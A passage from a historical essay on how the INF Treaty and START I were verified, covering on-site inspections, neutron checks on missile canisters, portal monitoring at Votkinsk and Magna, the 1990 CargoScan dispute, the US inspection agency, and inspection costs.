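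At the base, a Soviet officer spends up to an hour explaining the site diagram, the number of treaty items present and any safety hazards. The inspectors then have 24 hours. The two team chiefs may agree to add up to eight more, though no team did so in the first three years. The inspectors carry tape measures, scales, compasses, torches, seals that reveal tampering and two Polaroid cameras. They can measure a garage and, if a missile stage would fit, look inside. After the inspection, they have about four hours to write a factual report, which both team chiefs sign. Each side keeps a copy.

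*Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an online extract from Harahan's history, records that each government had used its full quota of 60 inspections by the end of the third year. By June 1994, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's figures, each had made 105, again the maximum (3 × 20 + 3 × 15).

### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

The Soviet Union had said that it would convert several SS-20 bases for the SS-25, a mobile ICBM with a single warhead. The INF Treaty did not ban the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres. But the missile travelled in a sealed canister, and the Americans feared that some of those canisters might contain an SS-20. Ruling this out was the hardest problem at those bases, and measurements could not settle it. American negotiators thought that the number of warheads was the only difference they could rely on from outside the canister.

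Nuclear warheads give off fast neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall. Three warheads produce a different pattern from one. After long discussion, the Soviet Union agreed that inspectors could measure the neutrons from outside the canister. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base to record each missile's neutron pattern, and Soviet escorts confirmed these benchmark readings on the spot. The two governments wrote the full procedure into an agreement of 21 December 1989.

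At a converted base, the inspectors set up their detector beside each canister while the hosts watched, and both sides recorded the data. The inspectors accepted the missile as an SS-25 if the reading differed from the benchmark by no more than 50 per cent. Otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister and let the inspectors look inside.

Even such a wide margin was enough to distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25. With a hypothetical SS-25 benchmark of 100 counts in a given time, any reading from 50 to 150 would pass. An SS-20, whose three warheads gave off about three times as many neutrons, would read close to 300. A narrower margin would have caught few extra SS-20s and caused many more false alarms, since the weather, the detector's position and small differences between warheads could all shift a reading. A false alarm did little harm, because opening the canister resolved it.

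However, the measurement counted warheads, and a government could remove some. An SS-20 carrying only one might have given a reading much like an SS-25's. This may be why the inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever its reading. If one canister in nine held an SS-20 that had passed the neutron test, inspectors would have had a one-in-nine chance of finding it on a single visit. That chance is small, but a government would not want to risk the treaty on it several times a year.

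### When something did not match

When inspectors saw something that did not match the memorandum, they first asked the senior escort to explain it. If the answer did not satisfy them, they could describe the problem in the report as an ambiguity and ask for a photograph. An escort took it with the inspectors' camera, so that the hosts controlled what was in the frame, and took a second for the hosts' files. The two governments then decided whether to raise the matter in the treaty's joint commission or let it drop.

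Two cases at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona never got that far. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd, who escorted Soviet teams in the western United States, described both in an interview that Harahan reprints. In the first, the Soviet inspectors noticed that several training versions of the American cruise missile looked different. They spent about an hour asking why, and the Air Force explained that crews used one to practise fuelling and the others for different kinds of training. In the second, some canisters returned from overseas were 20 inches shorter than those in the memorandum's photographs.

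Boyd inferred that his visitors suspected the United States of having more models of the missile than it had declared. The suspicion was reasonable, and they raised it through a series of questions without accusing anyone. They did not list either difference as an ambiguity, and only noted in their report that some of the trainers did not have the configuration given in the memorandum.

It is hard to know how typical these cases were. Team chiefs could not discuss their findings in public. When Soviet journalists at an airport in Riga asked Lajoie about the treaty in December 1988, he said that both sides were carrying it out irreproachably, but he was unlikely to voice a complaint in that setting. Harahan worked for the agency he was writing about, and other government departments reviewed his book before publication. He would have had little trouble including a story about short canisters,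 but he might have had to leave out a dispute that embarrassed either government.

### Declared sites only

Inspectors could go only within the boundaries drawn on the site diagrams. At Cape Canaveral in August 1988, a Soviet team could visit the old Pershing II launch complex, the assembly buildings and the road between them, but not the rest of the site, one of America's main rocket ranges. Inspectors had no right to visit undeclared sites, however suspicious, because the United States had dropped its earlier demand for inspection "anywhere, anytime".

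Lajoie could say "with great certitude" what was happening at the listed sites, but he called that only one view and thought that national technical means, which covered the whole country, were by far the more crucial tool. The treaty also made some missiles easier for satellites to see. Up to six times a year during the first three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the shelter roofs at a base for longer-range mobile missiles such as the SS-25. Soviet crews had to open the roofs and move the missiles and launchers outside within six hours, then leave them in view for up to six hours.

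That helped only at bases the Americans already knew about. It did not reveal missiles missing from the memorandum, such as the SS-23s later discovered in Eastern Europe.

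## 1988–2009: permanent monitoring at missile factory gates

Inspectors visiting bases could confirm that old missiles were gone, but not whether the Soviet Union was still making new ones. The INF Treaty also banned production, and this ban was hardest to check at Votkinsk, a closed city near the Ural Mountains. The missile plant there had assembled three of the banned types, including the SS-20. It still assembled the SS-25, the permitted missile that inspectors at converted bases had to distinguish from the SS-20.

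Harahan describes the difficulty of telling the SS-20 from the SS-25 in a chapter of his official history, available online as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. They differed most clearly above the first stage. The SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three, with a second stage of 3.07 metres. A satellite could photograph a railcar leaving Votkinsk, but not the missile inside it. Occasional visits would not have helped much, because the plant could have shipped SS-20s between them. To rule out hidden production, inspectors had to stay at the gate and check everything large enough to hold a missile.

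Soviet negotiators had said openly that they would keep making a missile "outwardly similar" to a banned one, and they accepted the consequences. In Geneva they even proposed that American inspectors be allowed to weigh and measure the railcars and scan them with imaging devices, an offer that later caused a good deal of trouble.

The United States had no plant in the same position, because it assembled no missile with a stage resembling a banned one. But both governments wanted inspection rights to be reciprocal, so the treaty gave Soviet inspectors a former production plant to watch instead. This was Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II from 1982 until June 1987. The Soviet inspectors can't have learned much there about American compliance, since the plant had stopped making those motors a year before they arrived. Moscow did get equal treatment,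 with a permanent post at a working American defence plant, the only one ever under continuous Soviet inspection.

The monitoring could last up to 13 years, but both posts depended on production at Votkinsk. Both sides would lose the right to monitor if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one.

### Thirty inspectors at each gate

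Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. The first American team, led by Colonel Douglas Englund, reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. According to Harahan, its compound covered about two and a half acres and stood 50 yards from the plant's main exit, beside the railway line and the road. The inspectors watched everything that left the plant, day and night, and patrolled its 4.7-kilometre perimeter, but they could not go inside. A duty officer and three inspectors staffed each shift, and Soviet escorts had to be present whenever the Americans measured anything. The measurements went into a monthly joint report, with an original for each side.

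A contractor, Hughes Technical Services, soon supplied most of the residents. Its 23 employees included engineers, electronics technicians, Russian linguists and cooks. In a letter that Harahan reprints, Phyllis Sanders, who arrived in 1991, recalled that everyone, including the nurse, worked several 12-hour shifts a week, watching traffic at the gate from a small metal building. To leave the compound, the inspectors had to request Soviet permission a day ahead.

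The treaty set a size threshold for inspection, so inspectors did not have to examine every van and lorry, and the host did not have to show them anything too small to matter under the treaty. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The Americans had to declare any departing vehicle large enough to hold a Pershing II first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. Each declared vehicle had to leave by a special road through the Soviet inspection area, where inspectors measured its cargo. The two governments lowered the length threshold to 3.25 metres in December 1989.

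The two teams used different equipment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year*, the Americans at Votkinsk had 28 television cameras by the summer of 1989, while the Soviet team at Magna had four. An American infrared scanner measured each vehicle, and a computer used the result to determine whether the vehicle could hold a treaty-limited item. Soviet inspectors made the same check with a long black-and-white striped pole.

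The pole was probably good enough for the Soviet inspectors, who mainly had to check whether an object was too long. American officials admitted to the newspaper that their technology had sometimes been "overkill" and that complicated instruments had caused delays. But the Americans also had the harder task of identifying the missile inside a canister, and measuring the outside could show only that the missile was large.

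### CargoScan and the second stage

The treaty gave the Americans two ways to look inside missile canisters leaving Votkinsk. One was that, eight times a year, they could pick a canister and have the Soviet side remove the end cap to show which missile it held. If 40 missiles left the plant in a year and one was an SS-20, eight random openings would have had a one-in-five chance of finding it. With five SS-20s among the 40, the chance of finding at least one would have risen to about 69 per cent, so the Soviet Union would have taken a large risk by trying to rebuild a force this way.

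The other method was an X-ray system called CargoScan, which was meant to check every missile. A cable would pull the railcar through a special building, where a beam would pass through the car, the canister and the missile. Inspectors could measure the length and diameter of the second stage from the image. They needed to tell 2.87 metres from 3.07. The American government regarded the system as critical and would not consider the monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational until CargoScan worked.

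The X-ray machine did not exist when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, and it took a long time to build. The Los Angeles Times put its cost at $6 million to $14 million. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican opponent of the treaty, complained that it should have been at Votkinsk by December 1988. Harahan recounts that the two governments did not sign the detailed rules for its use until 21 December 1989, and that the Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990.

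Soviet officials objected that an X-ray powerful enough to measure a rocket stage through a railcar might show much more than its length. The Los Angeles Times reported that, depending on its power and scope, the scanner could reveal details of the rocket motor, including the composition of its solid fuel. The SS-25 was one of the most modern missiles in the Soviet arsenal, and the treaty did not limit it. The rules therefore let the Americans view only a "slice" of the missile. Before the machine arrived, Soviet officials asked for extensive test results to confirm that it would pick up nothing more, and American officials privately called these requests reasonable. The Soviet Union also had the right to install an X-ray machine at Magna, but American officials doubted that it would.

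The American side also suspected that the Soviets might hide an SS-20 in the canister of a more capable missile, and the newspaper wondered why anyone would do this. One possible reason is that the SS-20 carried more warheads, though Nitze had already explained why a hidden missile would be of little use.

### The dispute of March 1990

American experts tested CargoScan early in 1990 and declared it ready. In late February, however, Soviet officials at Votkinsk raised objections that, according to Harahan, concerned storage of the magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures, and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point and argued that the treaty and the December agreement already authorised him to use the system, but the Soviet officials disagreed.

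On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. Peterson's inspectors measured it in the usual way and asked to scan it. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, described what followed in a newspaper article, *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015). The White House asked the Kremlin for a pause, and the two sides agreed to move the railcar into an inspection building inside the American compound. The railcar stayed there for more than a week while Soviet guards and American inspectors watched it together. The guards put their rifles on the floor, and the two groups threw a foam football around to pass the time.

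The plant's managers were under more pressure because their customer, the Soviet Defence Ministry, fined them for late deliveries. The managers told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, only half-jokingly, for help paying them.

On the evening of 9 March, Soviet officials announced that the railcar was leaving and that others would follow without a scan. Peterson replied that they had denied the United States a treaty right. He had the railcar photographed and asked the Soviet side to open the canister, which the treaty also entitled him to do. They opened it, and by torchlight the inspectors saw three stages, as they would expect in an SS-25. The railcar then left. Later that day two more missiles left the plant. Inspectors examined these railcars by hand but could not X-ray them.

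The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets*, published a few days later, dates all three departures to Saturday 10 March, but Harahan and Lifflander both say the first railcar left on Friday 9 March. The article also says the CargoScan agreement was over a year old, when it was less than three months old. This error makes the Soviet side look slower than it was.

James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested in a letter to Shevardnadze, which was thought to be the highest-level complaint either government had yet made about the treaty. Both governments then sent small delegations to Votkinsk, led by George Look, a Pentagon representative on the treaty's joint commission, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defence industry. The delegations spent five days going over the machine and its procedures with the people who would use it. The Americans agreed to technical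 and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns, and according to Harahan the system could still do everything the December agreement allowed. By the end of March, the inspectors were scanning every missile railcar that left the plant.

It probably helped that the disagreement was narrow. The Soviet side did not dispute that the Americans could measure the second stage, and worried mostly about how the machine worked and what else it might record. Engineers could address those worries by changing procedures, without reopening the treaty. The right to open a canister also mattered, because it gave Peterson another way to check the first missile while his superiors argued about the X-ray. According to Lifflander, Washington then classed the episode as an "ambiguity", not a violation.

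Lifflander recalled that Helms and other American critics of the treaty had already been using the delays to argue that nobody could verify such agreements. The columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak wrote that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on unarmed American technicians. Lifflander, who was there, said that the guards carried rifles, not pistols, and never pointed them at anyone. He gave this account 25 years later and was defending work he had been proud of, but he was in a much better position to know than the columnists were.

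A week earlier, news had broken that East Germany had been holding SS-23 missiles, and the Bush administration worried that opponents would use both stories against the strategic arms treaty it hoped to sign that year. The critics had a case, because the United States had lacked the instrument it considered essential for some 20 months, and when it finally had one, three missiles left without a scan. Inspectors had, however, looked inside the first canister. By Nitze's standard of effective verification, the other two missiles hardly mattered, because even if both had been SS-20s, they would have given the Soviet Union no significant military advantage.

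### START I: from finding a banned missile to counting permitted ones

START I kept permanent monitoring but used it for a new purpose, counting missiles. The SS-25 was now a treaty-limited item, and the United States wanted to know how many the Soviet Union had, including spares it might hide and load onto launchers in a war. The treaty capped non-deployed mobile ICBMs at 250 on each side, a limit that was useful only if the other side could count them. Before START, American analysts had estimated production from satellite images. As the Congressional Research Service explains, satellites did not watch the plants all the time, and many vehicles leaving a busy plant did not carry missiles. Inspectors at the gate could count each missile as it left.

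Reciprocity was again awkward because the United States had never deployed a mobile ICBM and so had no plant that obviously qualified. To persuade Moscow to accept monitoring, American negotiators agreed to classify the Peacekeeper, a silo-based missile, as mobile. This opened a Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah, to Soviet monitors.

The rules, set out in the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, differed from those of the INF Treaty in ways that suited the new purpose. At least 30 minutes before a large object reached the gate, an escort had to say whether it was a missile and, if so, give its type in writing. The monitors read the canister's unique identifier and measured the canister at points the escort chose. They had no right to open or X-ray it, and it could leave once they had finished measuring.

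The monitors could be stricter about a canister that the host said held no missile. The host had to prove it by opening the canister, taking out the contents or letting the monitors X-ray them, and could choose which. This made sense under a numerical limit, because a missile that the host had declared and whose serial number the monitors had recorded was already in the count. A government that wanted an extra one would have tried to get it out of the gate as something else. The INF inspectors had instead worried that a banned missile would leave the plant under the name of a permitted one.

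At plants that made mobile missiles with several warheads, monitors could check up to five times a year that no first-stage motors were leaving with their nozzles attached, presumably because workers could have finished the missiles somewhere out of sight. A later amendment allowed trains to leave the gate just to turn round, provided that two monitors went with the railcar and nobody unloaded it on the way.

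The Soviets had also become more ambitious about equipment. The U.S. State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, another annex to the treaty, lists what each government could install. The Soviet list still had measuring poles and added television cameras that could measure vehicles remotely, infrared and magnetic sensors, and a cable along the fence that would signal a possible break and its location. The American list was similar and included devices to confirm that nobody had tampered with the data.

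Russia seems never to have used its list at Promontory. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the American post by then, refers only to a plant where Russian monitoring "was to be located". Russia's right to set up monitoring there lapsed on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the Peacekeeper. In January 1995 the United States began START monitoring at two plants, one in Votkinsk and the other in Pavlograd, Ukraine, where the rail-mobile SS-24 had been assembled. The United States and Ukraine ended monitoring at Pavlograd that May.

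For more than six years, the Americans at Votkinsk used the same compound for monitoring under both the INF Treaty and START I. When the INF monitoring rights expired, the Russian inspectors left Magna on 31 May 2001. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I, so for the next eight and a half years only Russia had foreign monitors living outside a missile plant.

### Why the Americans left Votkinsk

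START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009. On 20 October, while the two governments were negotiating its successor, their representatives in Geneva signed an agreement to close the American post by that date. Russian officials had little reason to extend the arrangement. A source close to the talks told RIA Novosti that no Russians had monitored an American plant since 2001 and that there were plenty of other ways to verify the new treaty (*Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S*, 2009). Russia was also about to introduce a new missile, the RS-24, and the commander of its missile forces had said that assembly and deployment would start once START I expired.

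Reports conflict on how hard the United States tried to keep its inspectors at Votkinsk. According to RIA Novosti, Washington insisted that monitoring there should continue. The Washington Times (2009) cited officials who said that the Obama administration had decided not to seek an agreement to keep the inspectors there. Both reports could be partly true, because American negotiators may have asked for factory monitoring in the new treaty at some stage even though they had accepted that the existing post would close.

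In Washington, each party blamed the other. Obama officials told Congress that they had been "stuck" with an arrangement made by the Bush administration. Paula DeSutter, who had headed verification under Bush, replied that there had been no arrangement, only a proposal she had sent to Moscow in November 2008. The proposal left out Votkinsk because the Bush administration did not intend to limit missiles and so did not need to count them all. Obama did want to limit missiles, she said, and should therefore have kept the inspectors. She was right that the case for counting missiles at the factory gate depends on what the treaty limits, but she did not say how Obama could have got Russia to let the inspectors stay.

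Republicans in Congress thought the loss of the monitors was serious. One Senate aide told The Washington Times that Russia "could deploy hundreds of missiles" once the inspectors had gone, and another said that nobody could count mobile missiles from space. The first claim looks exaggerated. The Congressional Research Service found that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s, and at that rate even a hundred would take about 15 years. Production could have risen after the inspectors left, but a large increase would have required more workers, deliveries and railway traffic, which American intelligence would have had a fair chance of noticing. A few extra missiles a year would have been much harder to detect, and the inspectors at the gate had been able to rule them out for that plant. The Brookings Institution's *The End of START*, written that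 week, called finding another way to count "probably a soluble problem". New START replaced the monitors with advance notice of each missile leaving the factory.

The last 20 American inspectors left Votkinsk on 4 December 2009, AFP (2009) reported in *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact*. The closing agreement, reproduced in an American diplomatic cable that Scoop published as *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009), required them to write a final monthly report and to take their equipment home or hand it over. They also had to return the buildings that Soviet workers had built for them in the first year of the INF Treaty: a warehouse, a headquarters that the agreement calls the Roosevelt Building, and three residences named after Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln.

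## From 1988: the inspection agency and the cost of hosting inspectors

The Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in a few months in 1988 because no part of the American government had done such work before. The agency sent inspectors to Soviet missile sites and escorted Soviet inspectors at American ones. Its escorts had to show the visitors everything the treaty entitled them to see and, as far as possible, keep them from seeing anything else. The first American inspectors at Votkinsk belonged to this agency, and the last worked for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

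### Setting up the agency

A week before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, a ten-person task force under Brigadier General Eugene Daniel began planning how the United States would carry it out. "There was no money", Daniel recalled in Harahan's history, "no people for a new agency, no structure". Some experts expected the Senate to approve the treaty by 1 April 1988, in which case inspections might have started in May. By early estimates, the work would require up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

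The task force had to decide where to place the new agency. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was one candidate, but it had only 188 employees and a budget of $29 million, about a quarter of the estimated cost of inspection. The Defense Department had 3.3 million people and a budget of $293 billion. It also ran the bases that Soviet inspectors would visit, and the service chiefs were uneasy about having them there. State Department and arms control officials wanted a larger role, but the task force recommended the Pentagon. On 15 January 1988, Reagan told the secretary of defense to create the agency.

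Lajoie, who spoke Russian and French, took charge on 1 February. Forty people joined him a week later in a large vacant office in Washington. His principal deputy came from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, his deputy for negotiations from the State Department, and his deputy for counterintelligence from the FBI.

The agency's job was monitoring. Lajoie said his inspectors recorded what they found and sent the data to Washington, where other officials judged compliance. This probably made inspections easier to run, since both sides could sign a list of facts without agreeing on what they meant.

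Lajoie interviewed and chose all the team chiefs himself. On Soviet territory they would have to make decisions about the treaty on the spot, without direct contact with Washington. He had no time to write full procedures or run a long training course, so he looked for officers who knew the Soviet Union and, above all, for "somebody whose judgment I could trust". Most of the first 20 had served for at least 15 years, spoke Russian and had led small units.

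Many of the early recruits were former attachés, officers posted to an embassy to follow the host country's armed forces. Others had trained as foreign area officers, who specialise in the language and politics of a region. Some recruits had served in the American military mission in Berlin, according to Willford's *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (1997). A typical ten-person team had a military chief, a civilian deputy, two linguists, and a mix of missile specialists and technical analysts. Some of the missile specialists came from the Pershing and cruise missile units that the treaty was abolishing, and could explain to their colleagues how such units worked.

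The agency trained them mainly by rehearsal. Between 15 April and 9 June 1988, it held full-scale mock inspections at 31 American missile sites in the United States and Europe. Some agency members played the inspectors and others the escorts, and the base staff learned what to expect. The sites that had to prepare included a General Dynamics factory in San Diego and Redstone Arsenal, an army missile depot in Alabama. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* quoted the depot's commander as saying that the inspections would be "a new and different experience for us".

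The agency was ready on time, but only because its staff regularly worked 60 to 70 hours a week. In a November 1989 law, reproduced in the US legal code under *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, Congress found that the country had not been "fully prepared" for the number of people that inspections required. It ordered the agency to keep a database of Americans with the right language and technical skills. Congress was thinking of START, which might require inspections at about 2,500 places in the Soviet Union, compared with 120 under the INF Treaty.

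### Inspecting abroad and escorting at home

Flying every team from Washington to a Soviet base and back would have made it hard to meet the treaty's deadlines. Lajoie therefore set up gateways at air bases near Frankfurt and Tokyo. Teams could collect their equipment there, enter the Soviet Union, and return to the gateway to prepare for another trip. The American ambassador in Moscow, Jack Matlock, warned that his embassy could not support so many visitors under the existing limit on diplomatic staff. The two governments raised the limit so that he could add a six-person unit to meet incoming teams.

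The Soviet Union hosted more inspections than the United States because it had far more sites. Harahan's chronology records 244 American inspections and 96 Soviet ones in the first treaty year. On the day Lajoie gave his talk, 87 of his people were in the Soviet Union and 41 Soviet inspectors were at American bases. He said his Soviet counterpart, Major General Vladimir Medvedev, had to give much more attention to escorting because there were always Americans in his area.

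Medvedev oversaw the inspections and also directed the Soviet communications centre for treaty messages. Washington divided these jobs between the Pentagon and the State Department. The Soviet government set up small support units for its inspectors in its Washington embassy and its San Francisco consulate. At Magna it changed the leader of its resident team about every two months. Nine men led the team in the first three years, and Anatoliy Samarin did so four times.

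Only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties to the treaty, but *Implementing the INF-Treaty* points out that Soviet inspectors also needed the consent of the Western European countries where American missiles were based. Lajoie found that the Dutch, Belgians, Germans, British and Italians each had a slightly different idea of what "full escort" meant. His agency had to agree on an approach with all five before the first Soviet team arrived.

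In his talk, Lajoie predicted that the agency would have a "very modest mission" within three years unless it took on other treaties. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush told it to prepare for START and for agreements on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and conventional forces in Europe. Willford gives its staff as 241 at the end of 1990 and 517 a year later. In an encyclopedia entry published online with *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, Harahan puts the staff at 760 by 1994. Much of the growth came from the treaty on conventional forces, which had six official languages and required many inspections. The agency's European office alone grew from 20 people to 120.

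In October 1998 the Pentagon merged the agency and the successor to the Defense Nuclear Agency into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Ten years earlier, some officials had wanted to put the inspectors inside the Defense Nuclear Agency. Daniel and senior officers on the Joint Chiefs' staff opposed this because they thought a subordinate office would have trouble competing for people and money.

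### What an inspector could learn

An inspector counting SS-20s at a missile base may also learn secrets unrelated to the treaty, such as how many guards are on duty, what antennas are on the roofs, how well the crews maintain their vehicles and which officers seem unhappy with their jobs. This is not necessarily improper, because an inspector cannot avoid seeing what is in front of him.

The experience that made someone a good inspector also made him good at collecting intelligence. Lajoie wanted people who already knew the Soviet military, and an attaché's job is to gather information about foreign armed forces. His teams also included analysts from "various government agencies" who knew exactly what to look for. Soviet officers had good reason to suspect that these inspectors would collect intelligence beyond the missile counts, and American officers had the same reason to be wary of Medvedev's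 teams.

Even an inspection that followed every rule could reveal more than the treaty required. Lajoie remarked that at Votkinsk his inspectors were "poking around a Soviet ICBM" to verify a treaty that covered only shorter-range missiles. The United States had a similar problem at Magna, where the Hercules plant was part of a larger complex that still made other rocket motors.

Such risks help to explain why the United States gave up its most ambitious proposal. Early in 1987 it was still asking for inspections "anywhere, anytime", including at undeclared sites. While Moscow seemed certain to refuse, Washington did not have to think hard about granting the same right in return. Once the Soviet government began to accept inspection, American agencies and defence contractors had to consider what a Soviet team might see in their laboratories, intelligence stations and factories. The United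 States then narrowed its demand to declared sites.

If the treaty had kept the broader right, a Soviet team could have named an American factory that was building a secret bomber and said it suspected a hidden Pershing II there. If the managers had turned the inspectors away, the United States would have seemed to be breaking the treaty. If they had let the inspectors in, they would have had a few hours to cover up what they could. Moscow could have gained from the visit even if it knew the factory had no missiles. The treaty prevented this by limiting inspections to declared sites.

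The idea remained a possibility for START for a while. In 1988, according to Harahan, Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, and Nitze told senators that the next treaty might well need some form of "anytime, anywhere" inspection. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, thought it would probably be the right system. The case for it was stronger under START, which would limit weapons instead of banning them. But START would also open many more American sites to inspection, so granting the Soviets the same right would be more burdensome.

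### How hosts protected their secrets

Security measures began before the inspectors arrived. Each side gave the other a list of up to 200 inspectors for ordinary visits, another of up to 200 for the factory gates, and a separate list of aircrew. This gave the host's security services time to look up the names. The inspectors travelled on visas and could enter only through the agreed airports.

Lajoie said Soviet inspectors were "not diplomats, and they are certainly not tourists". American customs officers routinely searched their luggage and technical equipment. The two governments had agreed on standard cameras and measuring tools, which presumably made an unusual device easier to spot. But an annex to the treaty gave the inspectors some diplomatic protections. The host could not arrest them or interfere with their papers, and it had to respect the living quarters of those who stayed at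 the factory gates. If a government thought an inspector had abused these privileges, it could ask the other side for consultations.

The rules were tighter for inspectors who lived at a plant, because they had months to watch and listen. Their radios had to stay within the host's limits on power and frequency. They could build only a few structures of a fixed size outside the plant's perimeter and could not touch existing ones without permission. At Magna, the Americans put a double fence around the former Pershing area to separate it from the rest of the complex.

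At Votkinsk, the Soviet hosts controlled almost every trip outside the American compound. Phyllis Sanders, the nurse, wrote that the hosts refused requests to leave about as often as they granted them. When the Americans went out, they always had an escort and had to keep to the place and activity they had requested. Their outings included an Easter service and dinner with Soviet officials at a country house.

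In April 1989 the Soviet inspectors in Utah moved into a housing complex in West Jordan, about five miles from the plant, so their hosts had to consider the trip to work as well as the gate. Lajoie had about as many American escorts in Utah as there were Soviet inspectors.

Hosts could also put covers over equipment to protect secrets. A photograph in *A New Era in Arms Control*, a brochure by the inspection agency, shows inspectors examining a shrouded fighter aircraft during an inspection of conventional forces. Missile crews later did the same when inspectors counted re-entry vehicles. Covers work when inspectors need only a simple fact about an object, such as its type or number, and the secret lies in its details. They are much less useful when inspectors have to measure those details, as they did with the second stage of the SS-25.

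Private companies needed help with these choices because they had commercial secrets as well as military ones. In 1990 the Pentagon started a programme to prepare defence contractors for inspection, and in 1992 it reorganised the programme and put Lajoie's former agency in charge. The new version, the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program, advised government and company sites on what they might have to show and how to protect the rest. It also covered the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory.

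### Did inspectors steal secrets?

The agency took the possibility seriously, though its counterintelligence work seems to have been improvised at first. In Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*, a former officer recalls volunteering for this work while knowing "practically next to nothing about counterintelligence". He was left in charge because his immediate superior was away for a few months. Colleagues told him that the inspection teams were none of his business, so he focused on the people monitoring the factory gates.

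There seems to be no public case of an INF inspector causing a serious loss of American secrets. This is only moderately reassuring, since neither government would have wanted to publicise a successful theft, and a loss through many small observations would be hard to trace to any one visit. But inspectors would also usually have been a worse choice for spying than people in less conspicuous jobs. The host knew their names, searched their bags and watched them all day, and a scandal could have led to their government losing its own inspection rights.

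Some critics worried less about spying than about false confidence in inspection. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, called inspection "oversold" and said it could be the INF Treaty's major weakness. It argued that years of claims about Soviet cheating had persuaded Americans that only on-site inspectors could verify a treaty, so the Reagan administration had to include them for political reasons. Lajoie would have accepted part of this criticism, since he also thought satellites and other remote intelligence were more important than inspection.

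American officials generally considered the security risk manageable. In its 1989 law, Congress concluded that placing the inspection agency in the Defense Department had allowed the United States to protect "sensitive national security assets" while meeting the INF Treaty's obligations at a reasonable cost. The law also cited the director of central intelligence, who had said that a strategic arms treaty would require far more inspection than the INF Treaty did.

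### The bill

The early estimate of $120 million a year was about 0.04 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Divided among the 340 American and Soviet inspections in the first treaty year, it comes to roughly $350,000 each. An ordinary inspection must have cost less, because the estimate also covered the permanent operations at Votkinsk and Magna and a network of field offices. The estimate was also a forecast, made when officials expected to need up to 400 people, and the agency still had only 241 at the end of 1990.

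Transport could have been one of the largest expenses. Escort teams in Europe could not rely on commercial flights to meet the treaty's nine-hour deadline for reaching a site. Leasing a fleet of aircraft would have cost more than $50 million a year, so the agency asked the Air Force to carry the teams. This was cheaper, but some of the cost probably fell on the Air Force's budget.

*Costs of Treaty Verification and Compliance* (1990), a Congressional Budget Office study, broke down inspection and compliance costs by federal agency and compared them with what the United States might save through smaller forces and fewer weapons purchases. Comparing costs with savings is fairer than considering the inspection budget alone, but the result depends on how much of the savings would have occurred without a treaty.

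Preparing for inspections could take more effort than the inspections themselves. Before START took effect, the inspection agency held more than 170 mock inspections to prepare American sites. Those sites received 34 real inspections during the treaty's baseline period, from March to June 1995, or about one for every five mock inspections. The mock inspections also prepared bases for later inspections, but they took up the time of people who had other jobs.

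US law let the Pentagon bill the Soviet Union, and later its successor states, for certain costs of their inspectors' work in the United States. By 1993, bills unpaid after 180 days also accrued interest.

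## 1991–2009: START I's declarations, notifications, inspections and telemetry

Mock inspections in the early 1990s prepared staff at American bases for START I, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991. The treaty limited missiles instead of banning them, so an SS-25 on a Siberian road was probably legal. An American analyst who saw one had to work out whether Moscow had declared it.

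Nitze's argument that a hidden missile would become steadily less reliable was also weaker under START. The SS-25 stayed in service, so crews could train in the open, engineers could fire test missiles and depots could stock spare parts, all of which would have benefited a hidden SS-25.

When a treaty limits a weapon, inspectors also have to check the total number. Suppose Russia declares 90 SS-25s, nine at each of ten bases, but owns 95. A team that visits one base and finds nine has learned little about the extra five, which could be anywhere else.

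START I made each missile show up in several records. The owner declared it, reported its movements and let inspectors visit a sample of bases, while satellites watched and monitors counted new mobile missiles as they left the factory. *Verifying START*, an article from the Arms Control Association, argued that the combination would give the United States high confidence of detecting any militarily significant violation. It said each side would keep such a large force that only large-scale cheating could matter. For example, five extra single-warhead missiles would have added less than 0.1 per cent to the 6,000 warheads that the treaty allowed.

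Outsiders could not fully check that judgement. Congress commissioned a study of how to monitor the treaty from the Office of Technology Assessment, which delivered the full report in classified form in the summer of 1990. The public saw only a summary, *Verification Technologies* (1990).

### The memorandum of understanding

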